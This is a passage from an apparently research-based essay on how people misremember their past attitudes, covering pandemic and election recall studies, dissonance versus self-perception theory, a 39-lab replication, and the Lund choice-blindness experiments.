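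The regression also measures what the researchers call directional bias, a tendency to recall a rating as too high or too low, beyond any pull from the present rating. Vaccinated people recalled rating their risk of infection at 4.30 on average, when they had rated it 3.68. Unvaccinated people tended to make the opposite error, remembering less fear than they had reported. Both errors make people's own decisions about vaccination look more sensible.

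The researchers measured how strongly people identified with their vaccination status using statements such as "I am proud to be vaccinated against COVID-19", reworded for the unvaccinated. In both groups, people who identified more strongly made larger errors, and the two groups erred in opposite directions. The laboratory experiments had not settled whether people remember an attitude better when they care more about it. These results suggest that caring can make memory worse, as Greenwald's account would predict. But the researchers measured identification at the same time as recall, so they accept that they cannot tell which caused the other. People may have come to identify strongly with their choice because they misremembered what led to it.

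People who made larger directional errors also tended to judge politicians' handling of the pandemic more extremely. The correlation was 0.24 in this group, and 0.31 and 0.36 in the next two groups.

In the *Peer Review File*, which contains the referees' comments and the researchers' replies, one referee suggested that people might only be expressing general discontent when they answered questions about the past. The researchers controlled for life satisfaction and found the same pattern. The referee also thought that much of the result might be hindsight bias, the error people made in Fischhoff's experiment when they knew the answers. Most people were vaccinated, and most vaccinated people overestimated how worried they had been, as people might once they knew how serious the pandemic had become. However, hindsight alone would push vaccinated and unvaccinated people in the same direction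 unless they disagree about how the pandemic turned out, as many of them probably do.

The remaining study covered 5,121 people in ten countries. The researchers had no earlier answers from these participants, so they asked them to guess the results of a survey from the spring of 2020. The share who overestimated how many respondents had expected to fall ill ranged from 65 per cent in the United Kingdom to 92 per cent in Italy. In every country except Japan and Mexico, most participants underestimated how many had thought the illness serious.

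The same referee objected that people can misjudge what others thought without misremembering anything. The researchers replied that in their first German group, people's recollections of their own ratings had predicted their guesses about everyone else's, but they accept that such guesses are only a rough substitute for memory. The evidence about how people remember their own attitudes therefore comes from Germany and Austria, and the data from the ten countries add little to it.

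### Attempts to correct the memory

In January 2023 the same team tested whether people recall their attitudes better when they have a reason to. They asked 3,105 people in Germany and Austria to recall their answers from December 2021, and randomly assigned them to groups. One group could win a prize of 100 euros, with more entries in the draw for more accurate answers. Another group read about other people's recall errors, and a control group received neither the incentive nor the information.

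Neither the prize nor the information significantly improved recall, though the statistical tests could not rule out small effects. The information was also an odd way to teach people about the bias. Participants first guessed what share of another group had underestimated its earlier ratings, and then saw a figure that the researchers had varied at random between 10 and 90 per cent, so some read that hardly anyone had made this error. A plain explanation of the bias and its direction might have worked better, although most of the American voters who received one thought it did not apply to them.

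The prize was also small. The referee pointed out that in an earlier experiment on memory each participant could win 50 euros, whereas here a large group had a chance at a single prize. In July 2023 the researchers ran a new experiment with 906 vaccinated Germans, who had last answered the questions in 2021. They told half of the participants that one recalled answer, chosen at random, would be compared with the original. A perfect match won 25 euros, and the chance of winning fell as the gap between the answers grew. Of that half, 64 per cent won the money.

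This time people did better, though not on every question. The offer reduced the overestimate of past infection risk by 0.38 points, or about a quarter. It also weakened the influence of present views on what people recalled about wearing masks and trusting the government. Across all six questions combined, the researchers found less directional bias and slightly greater weight on the original answers, but much of the error remained.

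The researchers take this as a sign that people had a motive to misremember, which the money partly outweighed. As a check, they also asked participants what time of day they had completed the 2021 survey, which nobody has a reason to distort, and the money made no significant difference to those answers. This check is limited, because the statistical tests could not rule out a small improvement and people may remember too little about the time of day for payment to help. Money could also have made people think harder, even if they had no motive to misremember.

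The payment gave people no information about what they had thought in 2021, so their better answers came from something they already had, whether a faint memory or a more careful guess. A person's earlier attitude is therefore not always lost, even when their first attempt to recall it is badly wrong. But in ordinary life people are not paid to remember accurately, and they seldom have reason to doubt what first comes to mind.

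### Memories that moved away from the present

Boeltzig, Schubotz and colleagues (2026), in *Self-serving biases shape the relationship between future thinking and remembering of elections*, report memory errors that a simple pull towards the present cannot explain. They surveyed voters before and after the 2024 elections in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, and in the United States they also tested how well people remembered their own predictions. A week before the presidential election, 243 Americans rated who would win, whom they wanted to win, how fair the election would be, how they would feel about the result, and how much it mattered to them. A week after Trump won, they tried to recall those ratings.

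The table shows the average recalled rating minus the original, on scales from 1 to 7. On the questions about the winner, 1 meant definitely Kamala Harris and 7 definitely Trump, so a negative number means people remembered leaning more towards Harris than they had.

| Recalled rating | Harris voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|
| Who would win | −0.52 | −0.34 |
| Whom they wanted to win | −0.02 | −0.01 |
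| How fair the election would be | +0.18 | +0.64 |
| How positive they would feel | +0.52 | +0.16 |
| How important the result was | −0.13 | +0.16 |

Everyone knew by then that Trump had won. Hindsight bias should have made people remember expecting his victory, but both groups remembered being more confident of a Harris victory than they had been. Harris voters felt worse about the result than they had predicted, and they also remembered their predictions as more positive than they were. That error exaggerated the change in their feelings, so their hidden share was negative.

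Boeltzig and colleagues suggest, as an untested idea, that people adjust their memories of how they felt to make sense of their present emotions. A Harris voter who feels crushed may conclude that she must have been confident that Harris would win. Ross's theory would give a similar explanation, in which people take their shock as evidence that they have changed and overestimate that change when they infer their earlier state. A slow drift in values would not cause such a shock.

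The fairness ratings fit the usual pattern better, at least for the winners. After the election, Trump voters rated it 2.14 points fairer than they had predicted, and their memory of that prediction shifted 0.64 of a point in the same direction, which gives a hidden share of about 0.3. Boeltzig and colleagues write in their summary that Harris voters remembered predicting a less fair election than they actually had, but the averages show a small shift the other way, which could easily be chance.

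People remembered almost perfectly whom they had wanted to win. But 86 per cent of them had chosen one end of the scale or the other before the vote, and few are likely to have switched sides in two weeks.

### Whether people had an attitude to remember

All of this evidence assumes that people held an attitude when the researchers first asked about it. As Lowenthal and Loewenstein (2001) recount, the political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that some people's answers to the same question varied almost at random from one interview to the next. He called this a pattern of "non-attitudes". A woman who made up one answer in 1973 and a different one in 1982 didn't change her mind, and she couldn't have recalled an opinion she never held.

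Other scholars think people do have stable attitudes but surveys measure them badly. Zaller and Feldman (1992), who describe this dispute, note that researchers cannot tell a systematic change of attitude from random fluctuation with only two interviews. Analyses of people interviewed three or five times suggest that nearly all the instability is random. Whichever side is right, much of the change recorded between two interviews may not reflect a real change of attitude.

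This weakens the results on party identification. Of the 1,276 people whose answers Niemi and colleagues compared, 329 gave a different identification in 1976 than in 1972. Only 36 of these had switched parties, and the rest had moved into or out of the independent category. Some of them were probably on the border, calling themselves Democrats one day and independents another, and would have been right to say that they had never changed.

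Random answers explain less of the other findings. Suppose that nobody's attitude changes, that everyone remembers theirs perfectly, and that each rating is the attitude plus a random error. A regression that predicts the remembered attitude from the two ratings would then give them the same weight:

weight = V / (2V + E)

where V is the variance of the attitude across people and E is the variance of the error. If the errors vary a quarter as much as the attitudes, each rating has a weight of 0.44. Noise can therefore make the present rating appear to influence people's memories when it has no influence, but it can't make it count for more than the past one, as it did in the election and pandemic studies, unless the past rating is noisier.

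The 2016 election study allows a check on this because it used the autumn ratings twice. When people recalled their May attitudes in the autumn, the autumn ratings were the current ones and had a standardised weight of 0.58. When people recalled their autumn attitudes in January, the same ratings were the past ones and had a weight of 0.38. The ratings were equally noisy both times but had more weight when they were current. A passing mood could still produce some of the difference, since people gave their current and recalled ratings in one sitting.

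Random answers also can't explain why vaccinated and unvaccinated people erred in opposite directions, or why the two groups of readers in the spanking experiments differed.

In Smith's survey, when interviewers put the same questions to the same people four to six weeks apart, 85.5 per cent gave the same answer on busing and 86.3 per cent on interracial marriage. But when people recalled their opinions from ten years earlier, 91.9 and 93.3 per cent gave the same answer they had just given for the present. Opinions can hardly be steadier over ten years than over six weeks, so many people must have repeated their present answer. This is compatible with non-attitudes, since people with no settled opinion could do the same, but they would then be claiming to have held for a decade a view they might not give again next month.

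Random variation also matters less for a population than for a person, because individual errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out. Smith, in *Is There Real Opinion Change?*, later argued that most changes in public opinion are slow, steady and largely explainable.

Non-attitudes are also probably rarer on the subjects people care about most. Converse found that people's answers were much more stable on what he called symbolic issues. *Attitude importance and attitude change* (1988) used data from the 1980 and 1984 presidential campaigns and found that attitudes people consider important change less than ones they consider unimportant. Values are presumably among the more stable attitudes. Someone who has ranked loyalty above fairness for twenty years has a real attitude to remember, so the objection is weakest against the larger argument about values. But because such rankings seldom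 change, researchers have had few chances to study how well people remember their old ranking after a change.

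## Changing an attitude to fit what one has done

Researchers can produce an attitude change instead of waiting years for one, and one of the oldest methods is to get people to act against what they think. Afterwards, their attitude fits the action a little better, and this happens without their hearing an accomplice or reading an article. If it also happens in ordinary life, people's own conduct could change their views without leaving any sign of outside influence.

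### Festinger's theory

The psychologist Leon Festinger published his theory of cognitive dissonance in 1957. He defined two thoughts x and y as dissonant "if not-x follows from y" (quoted in Gawronski and Strack, 2012, *Cognitive Consistency as a Basic Principle of Social Information Processing*). One of his examples is a person who is standing in the rain but sees no sign of getting wet. Festinger proposed that such conflicts are unpleasant, especially when the thoughts are important, and that people try to resolve them to relieve the discomfort.

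Most of the research concerns conflicts between an attitude and an action. Nobody can undo a past action, so people have to relieve the discomfort in some other way. They can change the attitude, find more reasons for what they did, decide that it doesn't matter, remind themselves of their good qualities, or deny that they were responsible.

In 1959 Festinger and James Carlsmith published the experiment that made the theory famous. Students spent an hour on dull tasks, such as turning pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then asked some of them to tell the next participant that the tasks were interesting, and paid them either $1 or $20 for the lie. A control group told no lie. All the students then rated how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to 5. The average was −0.45 in the control group, −0.05 among students paid $20, and 1.35 among those paid $1.

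On Festinger's theory, the students paid 20 dollars felt little discomfort because the money explained why they had lied. The students paid 1 dollar had lied for almost nothing. They couldn't take back the lie, so they came to think that the tasks had been fairly enjoyable. Many psychologists at the time would have expected the larger reward to have the larger effect.

Psychologists call this design induced compliance. Later researchers usually varied people's freedom to refuse instead of the payment. In the most common version, students write an essay in favour of a policy they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. The experimenter reminds some of them that they are free to decline and tells the others to start writing. The theory predicts that the students who were reminded will move further towards the position in their essay, because they cannot hold anyone else responsible for writing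 it.

### Bem's rival account

In 1967 Daryl Bem argued that these results don't require any inner conflict. He proposed that people often have only a faint sense of their own attitudes, and that a person in this state is "functionally in the same position as an outside observer". A listener who knows that a man was paid 20 dollars to praise a task learns little about what he thinks of it, but if he was paid 1 dollar, the listener may conclude that he enjoyed it. According to Bem's self-perception theory, the man draws the same conclusion about himself.

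Bem tested the idea by describing Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment to people who had not taken part and asking them to guess how a participant had rated the tasks. Their guesses followed the same pattern as the real ratings. The observers had told no lie to feel uncomfortable about, so discomfort was not needed to explain the pattern.

Critics replied that the observers knew less than the participants. A participant knows that he was bored before he told the lie, which should stop him from inferring that he enjoyed himself. Bem's account therefore depended on participants no longer having their original attitude in mind when they gave their final rating, so the dispute over what changes an attitude became one about memory.

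### Bem and McConnell's experiment

Bem and Keith McConnell tested this in a study published in 1970. They asked students how much control students should have over the courses their university offered. A week later, the students wrote essays against student control. Some could choose whether to write the essay and others could not. Afterwards, some gave their current attitude, while others tried to recall the answer they had given the week before.

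Students who had chosen to write the essay moved towards its position, as Festinger's theory also predicts. The students who tried to recall their earlier attitude wrongly placed it about where the others placed their current one. On average, then, the hidden share was close to 1, and students who had changed their minds within a week would have reported no change.

The result answers Bem's critics on one point, because the students evidently did not remember their old attitude accurately at the end. But it doesn't prove that they never felt any conflict. Bem and McConnell tested memory only after the essay, and a student may have remembered her view accurately when she agreed to argue against it. She could have felt uncomfortable, changed her attitude to relieve the discomfort, and only then forgotten the old one. A supporter of Festinger could even argue that the false memory helped relieve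 the discomfort.

Ross's theory explains the recall results equally well, whatever changed the students' attitudes. The experiment was also small. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024), a survey of such studies, lists it as having 48 participants in three conditions, or 16 in each.

### Why experiments could not settle the dispute

Bem and McConnell thought that choosing between the theories was "a matter of loyalty or aesthetics", but other psychologists kept looking for a decisive experiment. Two teams tried to make students more aware of their original attitude. Mark Snyder and Ebbe Ebbesen asked students to organise their thoughts on student control before they wrote against it. Michael Ross and R. F. Shulman waited until students had written the essay, then reminded them of what they had said a week earlier.

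Both teams reasoned that if Festinger was right, a clear memory of the old attitude would increase the conflict and produce more change. If Bem was right, it would produce less change, because the memory would be better evidence than the essay of what people thought. Snyder and Ebbesen's results favoured Bem, and Ross and Shulman's favoured Festinger.

Greenwald argued in *On the Inconclusiveness of "Crucial" Cognitive Tests of Dissonance Versus Self-Perception Theories* (1975) that each theory could just as well have predicted the opposite. A supporter of Festinger could say that a clearly stated attitude resists change, so people will relieve their discomfort in some other way. A supporter of Bem could say that behaviour reveals more when it contradicts a known position. If a priest famous for opposing abortion carries a placard in favour of it, an observer may infer that he supports it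 more strongly than anyone else on the march.

Greenwald thought the problem went beyond these two experiments. When results go against either theory, its supporters can blame the procedure. Bem could say that his observers had received the wrong information, and Festinger's supporters could say that the participants had relieved their discomfort in a way nobody measured. In the early 1960s, experimenters often had to ask one of the leading dissonance theorists whether a procedure should produce dissonance. Greenwald still thought both theories were useful for organising observations.

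He limited his argument to the effects of experiments on people's thoughts, and allowed that bodily reactions might provide a fair test of dissonance. Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper had tried something similar in 1974. They gave students an inactive pill and told some of them that it would make them tense. These students did not change their attitudes after writing an essay against their own view, apparently because they blamed the pill for their discomfort. The finding suggests that discomfort drives the change in attitude, although the experiment had only about ten students in each condition.

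### Does dissonance distort memory?

Bem and McConnell found a memory error in a dissonance experiment, but they were not testing whether dissonance caused it. In *False Memories for Dissonance Inducing Events*, Rodriguez (2013) reported finding no earlier test of the link. In 2014, he and his adviser, Deryn Strange, published the most direct test, an experiment with 121 participants in four groups.

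The students gave their views on a rise in tuition fees in an online questionnaire. Two days later, in the laboratory, they wrote an essay in favour of a rise, either by choice or because the experimenter told them to. They then answered questions about their attitude and their responsibility for the essay. The order of these questions varied between groups so that some students could deny responsibility before reporting their attitude. Finally, all the students tried to recall their original attitude and the instructions they had received.

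Those who had chosen to write the essay became more favourable to higher fees than those who had not chosen to, and they also remembered having been more favourable two days earlier. They were also more likely to misremember the instructions. As a check, the researchers gave the same two sets of instructions to 60 other students, who wrote essays they agreed with. Both groups made similarly few mistakes about the instructions, although with 30 students in each, the check could have missed a modest difference.

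The misremembered attitudes add little to what Ross's theory explains. If choosing to write the essay changed students' attitudes more, and students inferred their old attitudes from their new ones, the two groups' memories would differ even without dissonance. The mistakes about the instructions are more interesting, because a student can't infer what an experimenter said from her current view of fees. They suggest that acting against an attitude may also distort people's memory of why they acted, which would make the cause of a change harder for them to identify.

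Ross and Conway had objected that nobody can feel uncomfortable about a change they haven't noticed. That objection has less force here, because a student who opposes higher fees knows while writing that she disagrees with her essay. But the experiment depends on choice affecting attitudes, and a much larger later study of the same subject did not find that effect.

### A flaw in the free-choice experiment

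In another of Rodriguez's experiments, people chose between two smartphones. Those who faced a difficult choice later remembered it as easier and more satisfying than they had rated it at the time, whether he asked them immediately or two days later. This is a version of the free-choice experiment Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, in which people rate several items, choose between two they rated about equally, and rate everything again. They usually rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Dissonance theorists took this to mean that people relieve the discomfort of a hard decision by convincing themselves they chose well.

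In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen proved that the same pattern can appear when nobody's attitudes change, because ratings are imprecise and a person's choice reflects preferences that their ratings missed.

Suppose a woman likes one poster at 6 and another at 4, and her liking never changes. Each time she rates a poster, her answer is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. Her first ratings of the two posters have four equally likely outcomes.

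| Rating of the poster she likes at 6 | Rating of the poster she likes at 4 | Would a researcher treat the choice as hard? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | No |
| 7 | 3 | No |
| 5 | 3 | No |
| 5 | 5 | Yes |

The researcher offers her the pair only when she has rated both posters 5. She takes the one she likes better. When she rates them again, the chosen poster gets a 5 or a 7, averaging 6, and the rejected one gets a 3 or a 5, averaging 4. The chosen poster has apparently gained a point and the rejected one lost a point, so the researcher records a two-point gap where there was none before.

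Pairs that people really like equally would show no gap on average, so a sample containing both kinds of pair would show a positive gap even if every attitude stayed the same. This comes from selecting people on the basis of an imprecise rating, as did the slide towards the middle among the readers in the spanking experiments. It may also have affected the smartphone study, since people who rate a decision as unusually difficult will tend to give a milder answer the next time.

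The remedy is to ask a second group to rate the items twice before choosing. Their choice can't have influenced those ratings, so any gap in this group measures the flaw. Only a larger gap among people who rated, chose and then rated again would be evidence of real change. *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory* reports that Izuma and colleagues added control conditions to the experiment in 2010 and concluded that the flaw did not explain the whole effect. It also links the remaining change to people's memory of what they had chosen. If this is right, people whose attitude shifted after a choice often remember the choice, which gives them at least one clue about the cause.

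### Thirty-nine laboratories test induced compliance

Induced-compliance studies don't have this flaw, because the experimenter assigns people to conditions at random. Their weakness was that they were small. Sleegers and colleagues found 104 earlier studies that used essays and varied people's freedom to refuse, with a median of 13.5 participants per condition. Detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology would take about 86 per condition. None of the studies had that many, and none had a plan registered in advance. With groups this small, chance produces some very large differences, and journals are more likely to publish these than results that show no difference.

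Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries for the largest test of the theory so far, reported in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. They based it on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, in which 30 students wrote about an alcohol ban on campus and the difference between conditions was very large, at 2.4 standard deviations.

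In all but two of the laboratories, students rated the policy at least a week before the experiment. The policy was nearly always a rise in tuition fees, and their average rating was about 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 9. In the laboratory, they were told that a university committee was considering the policy and wanted arguments in favour. The experimenter told some students that writing was completely up to them, and they signed a form saying so. The experimenter told others to begin. A control group, also free to refuse, suggested other topics for the committee to examine. Everyone had up to five minutes to write, and then rated the policy again.

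The reminder worked, since students who received it rated their freedom to decline at 6.50 out of 9, compared with 4.44 among those who only got instructions. The table shows the average change in attitude among the roughly 2,700 students with usable ratings from before and after. It also shows how conflicted students in the full sample said they had felt while writing, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Group | Change in attitude | Felt conflict |
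|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, free to refuse | 1.00 | 2.61 |
| Argued for the policy, told to write | 0.97 | 2.66 |
| Wrote about other topics, free to refuse | 0.47 | 1.89 |

Freedom to refuse made no detectable difference. The estimated effect was 0.017 standard deviations, and the true effect is unlikely to be larger than 0.11, which is about a fifth of a point on the scale. Neither excluding students who had ignored the instructions nor using a longer measure of attitude changed the result. Results did not differ significantly between laboratories.

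The effect of arguing for the policy at all did survive. Students who did so moved about half a point further toward supporting it than those who wrote about something else. But even the students who had argued for higher fees were still firmly opposed on average, ending at about 2.6 out of 9.

### What could explain the remaining effect

Students who argued against their own view felt more conflict and discomfort, which fits Festinger's theory better than Bem's. But those who felt worse were less favourable to the policy afterwards, and these feelings did not account for the essay's effect. Perhaps the students most strongly opposed to the policy felt worst and were also the least likely to change their attitude. Vaidis and colleagues note that people who changed their attitude early may also have recovered before they were asked about their feelings.

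A simpler explanation is self-persuasion. Someone who spends five minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees may find that some are good. The table compares the explanations with the laboratory findings.

| Explanation | Does freedom to refuse matter? | Do writers feel conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Dissonance, as most later researchers understood it | Yes | Yes |
| Dissonance, if inconsistency alone is enough | No | Yes |
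| Self-perception | Yes | No |
| Self-persuasion | No | Not necessarily |
| What the laboratories found | No | Yes |

The missing effect of choice is as hard for Bem to explain as for Festinger's successors. A student who writes an essay because she was told to reveals little about what she thinks, so she should not infer her attitude from it. Self-persuasion and the broader version of dissonance fit the result better, but the experiment can't distinguish between them. The students did feel conflict, as dissonance requires, but those who felt more of it viewed the policy less favourably rather than more.

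### The replies

Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones, who study dissonance, replied that the students who got instructions had not felt compelled enough. Those students rated their freedom at 4.44 on average, close to the middle of the scale, so they may have felt free enough to experience dissonance too. Sleegers and colleagues agreed that the rating was higher than usual. But they found nine earlier studies in which the corresponding group had felt even freer, and the researchers had still interpreted the results as support for the theory.

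Pauer, Linner and Erb (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the data by how free each student had felt instead of by group. Among students who argued against their own view, only those who reported high freedom moved towards the essay's position. Dissonance theory predicts this, but the researchers did not assign these feelings at random. A student who detests the policy may both feel pushed into writing and refuse to change their mind. The original team also pointed out that the relationship was reversed in the control group, which the theory doesn't explain.

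Other objections concerned the pandemic, a nervous experimenter in a training video, the length of the essays and a short unrelated task at the start. Sleegers and colleagues answered that if a short task beforehand can eliminate the effect, the effect should rarely occur in daily life, where people are nearly always busy with something. They also worried that accepting every such explanation would make the theory impossible to refute, much as Greenwald had argued half a century earlier.

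The replication tested only one of the designs used to study this effect. In 1959, Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills found that women who went through a severe initiation to join a dull group rated it more highly than other participants did. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a later commentary, discusses research on military conscription, fraternity hazing and prophetic groups. These experiences are closer than five minutes of writing about fees to the ones that might change a person's values, but they are harder to study because people are seldom assigned to them at random.

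### How much the argument needs the theory

The first premise of the larger argument is that people recall their past attitudes as close to their present ones. This does not depend on dissonance, because voters who had written no essays made the same errors. The 2024 replication is evidence against the theory's account of attitude change. It did not ask students to recall their earlier answers, so it does not weaken most of the memory findings. But the 2014 experiment's claim that dissonance itself distorts memory now looks doubtful.

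The effect that survived is enough to support the idea that people's own actions can change their views. People who produce arguments for a position move slightly towards it, whether or not they were given a choice. That may be relevant to people who write with an AI assistant, but the shift was only half a point on the subject of tuition fees, and it was measured minutes after the essay, so we can't tell from it whether the change lasts.

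A society would be more likely to notice its values drifting if Festinger's dissonance theory is right. If attitudes change because people feel uncomfortable, the discomfort is a warning, and a person can ask what caused it. Zanna and Cooper's students suggest that people can blame the wrong thing, but the students did at least feel something. If Bem is right, or if people simply persuade themselves, attitudes can change without any warning.

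## Defending a view one never expressed: choice blindness

The larger argument also assumes that people explain and defend their new views as their own. The study in which students wrote in favour of higher tuition fees does not test this, because the students knew the position was not theirs. Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden tested it by showing people the opposite of an answer they had given minutes earlier, as if it were their own, and asking them to explain it. Many people gave reasons for the false answer, and a week later their attitudes had moved towards it.

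### Reasons that could not be the cause

In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people know little about what causes their own judgements. *The malleability of political attitudes* (Strandberg, 2020) describes two of their experiments. In one, two groups watched the same film, one of them with loud construction work outside the room. That group said the noise had spoiled their enjoyment, but they rated the film as highly as the other group did. In the other experiment, people chose among identical pairs of pantyhose laid out in a row and tended to prefer the pair on the right. They explained their choice by the quality or the knit, and nobody mentioned the position.

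Confabulation means sincerely giving reasons that cannot be the real causes of one's choice or view. The people who praised the knit believed what they said, and they gave the kind of reason that usually explains why someone prefers one garment to another.

Both experiments compared groups, so they show little about any one person. Position influenced the choices on average, but a researcher could not tell whether it had influenced a particular woman's choice. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) complained that researchers constantly cited Nisbett and Wilson's work but nobody was continuing it. They offered their own method as a remedy.

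### Swapping photographs

The method comes from card magic. In the first published experiment, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, 2005) showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then laid the photographs face down and slid one across the table, and the person picked it up and explained the choice. On three of the pairs, the experimenter used a hidden second card to hand over the face the person had rejected.

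People noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time. Afterwards the researchers asked them increasingly direct questions and let anyone suspicious pick out the swapped photographs. Even counting these later claims, people detected no more than 26 per cent. They did better when they could look for as long as they liked, but no better when the two faces were less alike. The researchers call this failure choice blindness.

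Independent raters found no difference in how certain, detailed or emotional people's explanations were for swapped and unswapped photographs. Some people mentioned features that only the face they had rejected had, so these could not have been their reasons for choosing. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn, so some trace of the real choice survived.

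The researchers then described the trick as a hypothetical experiment to the people who had noticed nothing, and 84 per cent of them said they would have spotted such a swap.

### Why sincere reasons prove little

People's reasons for a view are evidence that it is their own only if they give better reasons for their own views than for views someone else has planted. Suppose that 20 of every 100 answers people have accepted are not really theirs, and that they give fluent reasons for 90 per cent of both kinds. Then 18 of the 90 answers they defend fluently are not theirs. This is still one in five, so hearing the reasons doesn't help a listener judge whether an answer is really theirs. The people themselves can hardly judge any better, because they feel equally sure of both kinds.

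People explaining a swapped photograph were more likely to question their own motives, which was the one difference the raters found. They did so in only 5 per cent of cases, so a listener who relied on such doubts to detect swaps would miss nearly all of them.

Good reasons for a view are not always what caused it. Someone who defends a policy she never supported may come up with excellent arguments for it, and she may be right to keep the new view. Her arguments can help us judge whether the policy is wise, but they are weak evidence of whether she held that view yesterday or how she came to hold it.

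### Reversing survey answers

Most people care little about a preference between two strangers' faces, so the researchers turned to moral opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg gave a questionnaire on a clipboard to 160 people they stopped in a park. Everyone rated 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half rated general principles, such as whether protecting citizens' personal integrity matters more than promoting their welfare. The others rated current disputes, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism.

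Some of the statements on the first page were printed on a slip of paper, lightly glued over their opposites. When people folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there, leaving the reversed statements beside their original ratings. Someone who had strongly agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be allowed to. The experimenter asked people to read three statements aloud, two of them reversed, and explain their ratings. The experimenter also summed up each position as a question to make sure people understood what the rating meant.

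People corrected about 41 per cent of the reversed answers at the time. Counting the answers that they said afterwards had felt wrong, they noticed 47 per cent and accepted just over half. Of the 160 people, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversal, and many argued clearly for the opposite of their original answers.

The Lund team repeated the trick with political issues before a Swedish general election and published the results in 2013. They reversed people's answers and gave them a false summary of which political camp their answers matched. People again accepted more than half of the reversals, and their voting intentions moved towards the camp in the false summary. In both surveys, the researchers told people the truth soon afterwards and so could not find out whether the new opinions would have lasted.

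### False answers that changed attitudes

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues altered some of people's answers to political questions and waited a week before telling them. In the first of two experiments, 140 people at Lund University used a tablet to rate 12 statements about health care, education and the environment on a line from 0 to 100. The experimenter then went over four of the answers with them. The tablet had moved two of the four to the opposite side of the scale, so a person who had agreed with a policy now seemed to disagree with it.

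The researchers randomly assigned people to two groups. One group read each statement aloud and confirmed what their answer meant, and the other also explained why they held that view. Everyone could press a button to change an answer. People rated the same statements again on paper, mixed with new ones, a few minutes later and about a week later.

People corrected 48.4 per cent of the false answers. About a third of the people corrected neither of their two false answers, 40 per cent corrected one and 28 per cent corrected both. The second experiment repeated the procedure with 232 people, who corrected 50.4 per cent.

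The researchers then pooled both experiments. The table sums their estimates to show how far people's attitudes had moved, in points out of 100, from their original answers towards the false ones.

| What people did with the false answer | A few minutes later | About a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected it, gave no reasons | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Corrected it, gave reasons | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Accepted it, gave no reasons | 19.6 | 10.5 |
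| Accepted it, gave reasons | 30.3 | 20.2 |

Among people who accepted a false answer, those who argued for it shifted their views about 1.5 times as far as those who only confirmed it, and nearly twice as far a week later. By then, 41 per cent of the accepted answers in the first experiment and 47 per cent in the second had crossed to the other side of the scale, compared with 12 and 17 per cent of the answers the tablet had not altered.

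These comparisons make the results look more certain than they are. People chose whether to correct an answer, and those who accepted a false one had been less confident of their original answer, at 56 out of 100 against 70 in the first experiment. Less confident answers might have moved further anyway. Comparing all the switched answers with all the untouched ones is safer, because the tablet picked which answers to switch at random. After a week, the switched answers had moved 4.6 points further than the untouched ones in the first experiment and 7.3 points further in the second. If the switches that people corrected had no effect, the ones they accepted must have moved attitudes about twice as far, by roughly 9 and 15 points. The effect therefore remains, but it is smaller than in the bottom row of the table.

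It is less certain that giving reasons adds to the effect. People who gave reasons corrected about 10 percentage points more of the false answers, so the ones they accepted may have been on issues where their views were weaker. Across all the switched answers, giving reasons added only about 3 points to the effect measured minutes later in each experiment, which was not distinguishable from zero. This could mean that a real effect on the accepted answers was diluted by the corrected ones, or that there was no effect.

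People talked for between 36 seconds and more than four minutes. Among those who accepted a false answer, how long they talked made no difference to how far their views moved afterwards. Among those who corrected it, the views of people who took longer moved slightly further towards the false answer. The researchers noticed that some of them had begun to argue for the false answer before changing it back.

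*Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a review of consciousness research, describes this kind of lasting change as a "write-back" into a person's model of themselves. It attributes the change to the moral survey, but the 2012 researchers did not test for a lasting change.

### The reverse of recall bias

In recall bias, a person's present attitude distorts what they believe about the past. In the Lund experiments, the reverse happened, and a false belief about the past changed the present attitude. Participants still held their original views when the experimenter showed them an answer they had not given, but they later changed those views to fit what they thought they had said.

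Strandberg's team explain this by self-perception, Bem's idea that people infer their attitudes from their own behavior. They also suggest that each person had two records of the earlier answer: their memory of the real answer and the false answer on the screen. If people gave the two equal weight, their new attitude would fall halfway between them, which fits the ratings they gave a few minutes later. The team don't regard this as irrational, because people usually have good reason to trust a record of their own answers.

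In ordinary life nobody switches a person's answers, but recall bias can create the same kind of false belief. Suppose a man rates a higher petrol tax at 70 out of 100, and an article then brings him down to 40. When he later thinks the issue over, he treats what he remembers believing as evidence of what he really thinks and gives it the same weight as his present view. The table compares what happens if he remembers accurately with what happens if his memory hides 60% of the change, about the figure found among American voters in 2016.

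| Stage | Accurate memory | Hidden share of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial rating | 70 | 70 |
| Rating after the article | 40 | 40 |
| Rating he remembers giving | 70 | 52 |
| Rating after he thinks it over | 55 | 46 |

He goes back to supporting the tax if his memory is accurate, but stays opposed if it is biased. In the biased case, the article changed his attitude, the new attitude changed his memory, and the changed memory gave him less reason to return to his old view. The example assumes that people use a mistaken memory the way they used the false answer on the tablet. The Lund experiments did not test that, and a number on a screen is probably more convincing than a vague memory.

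### Whether the attitudes were shallow

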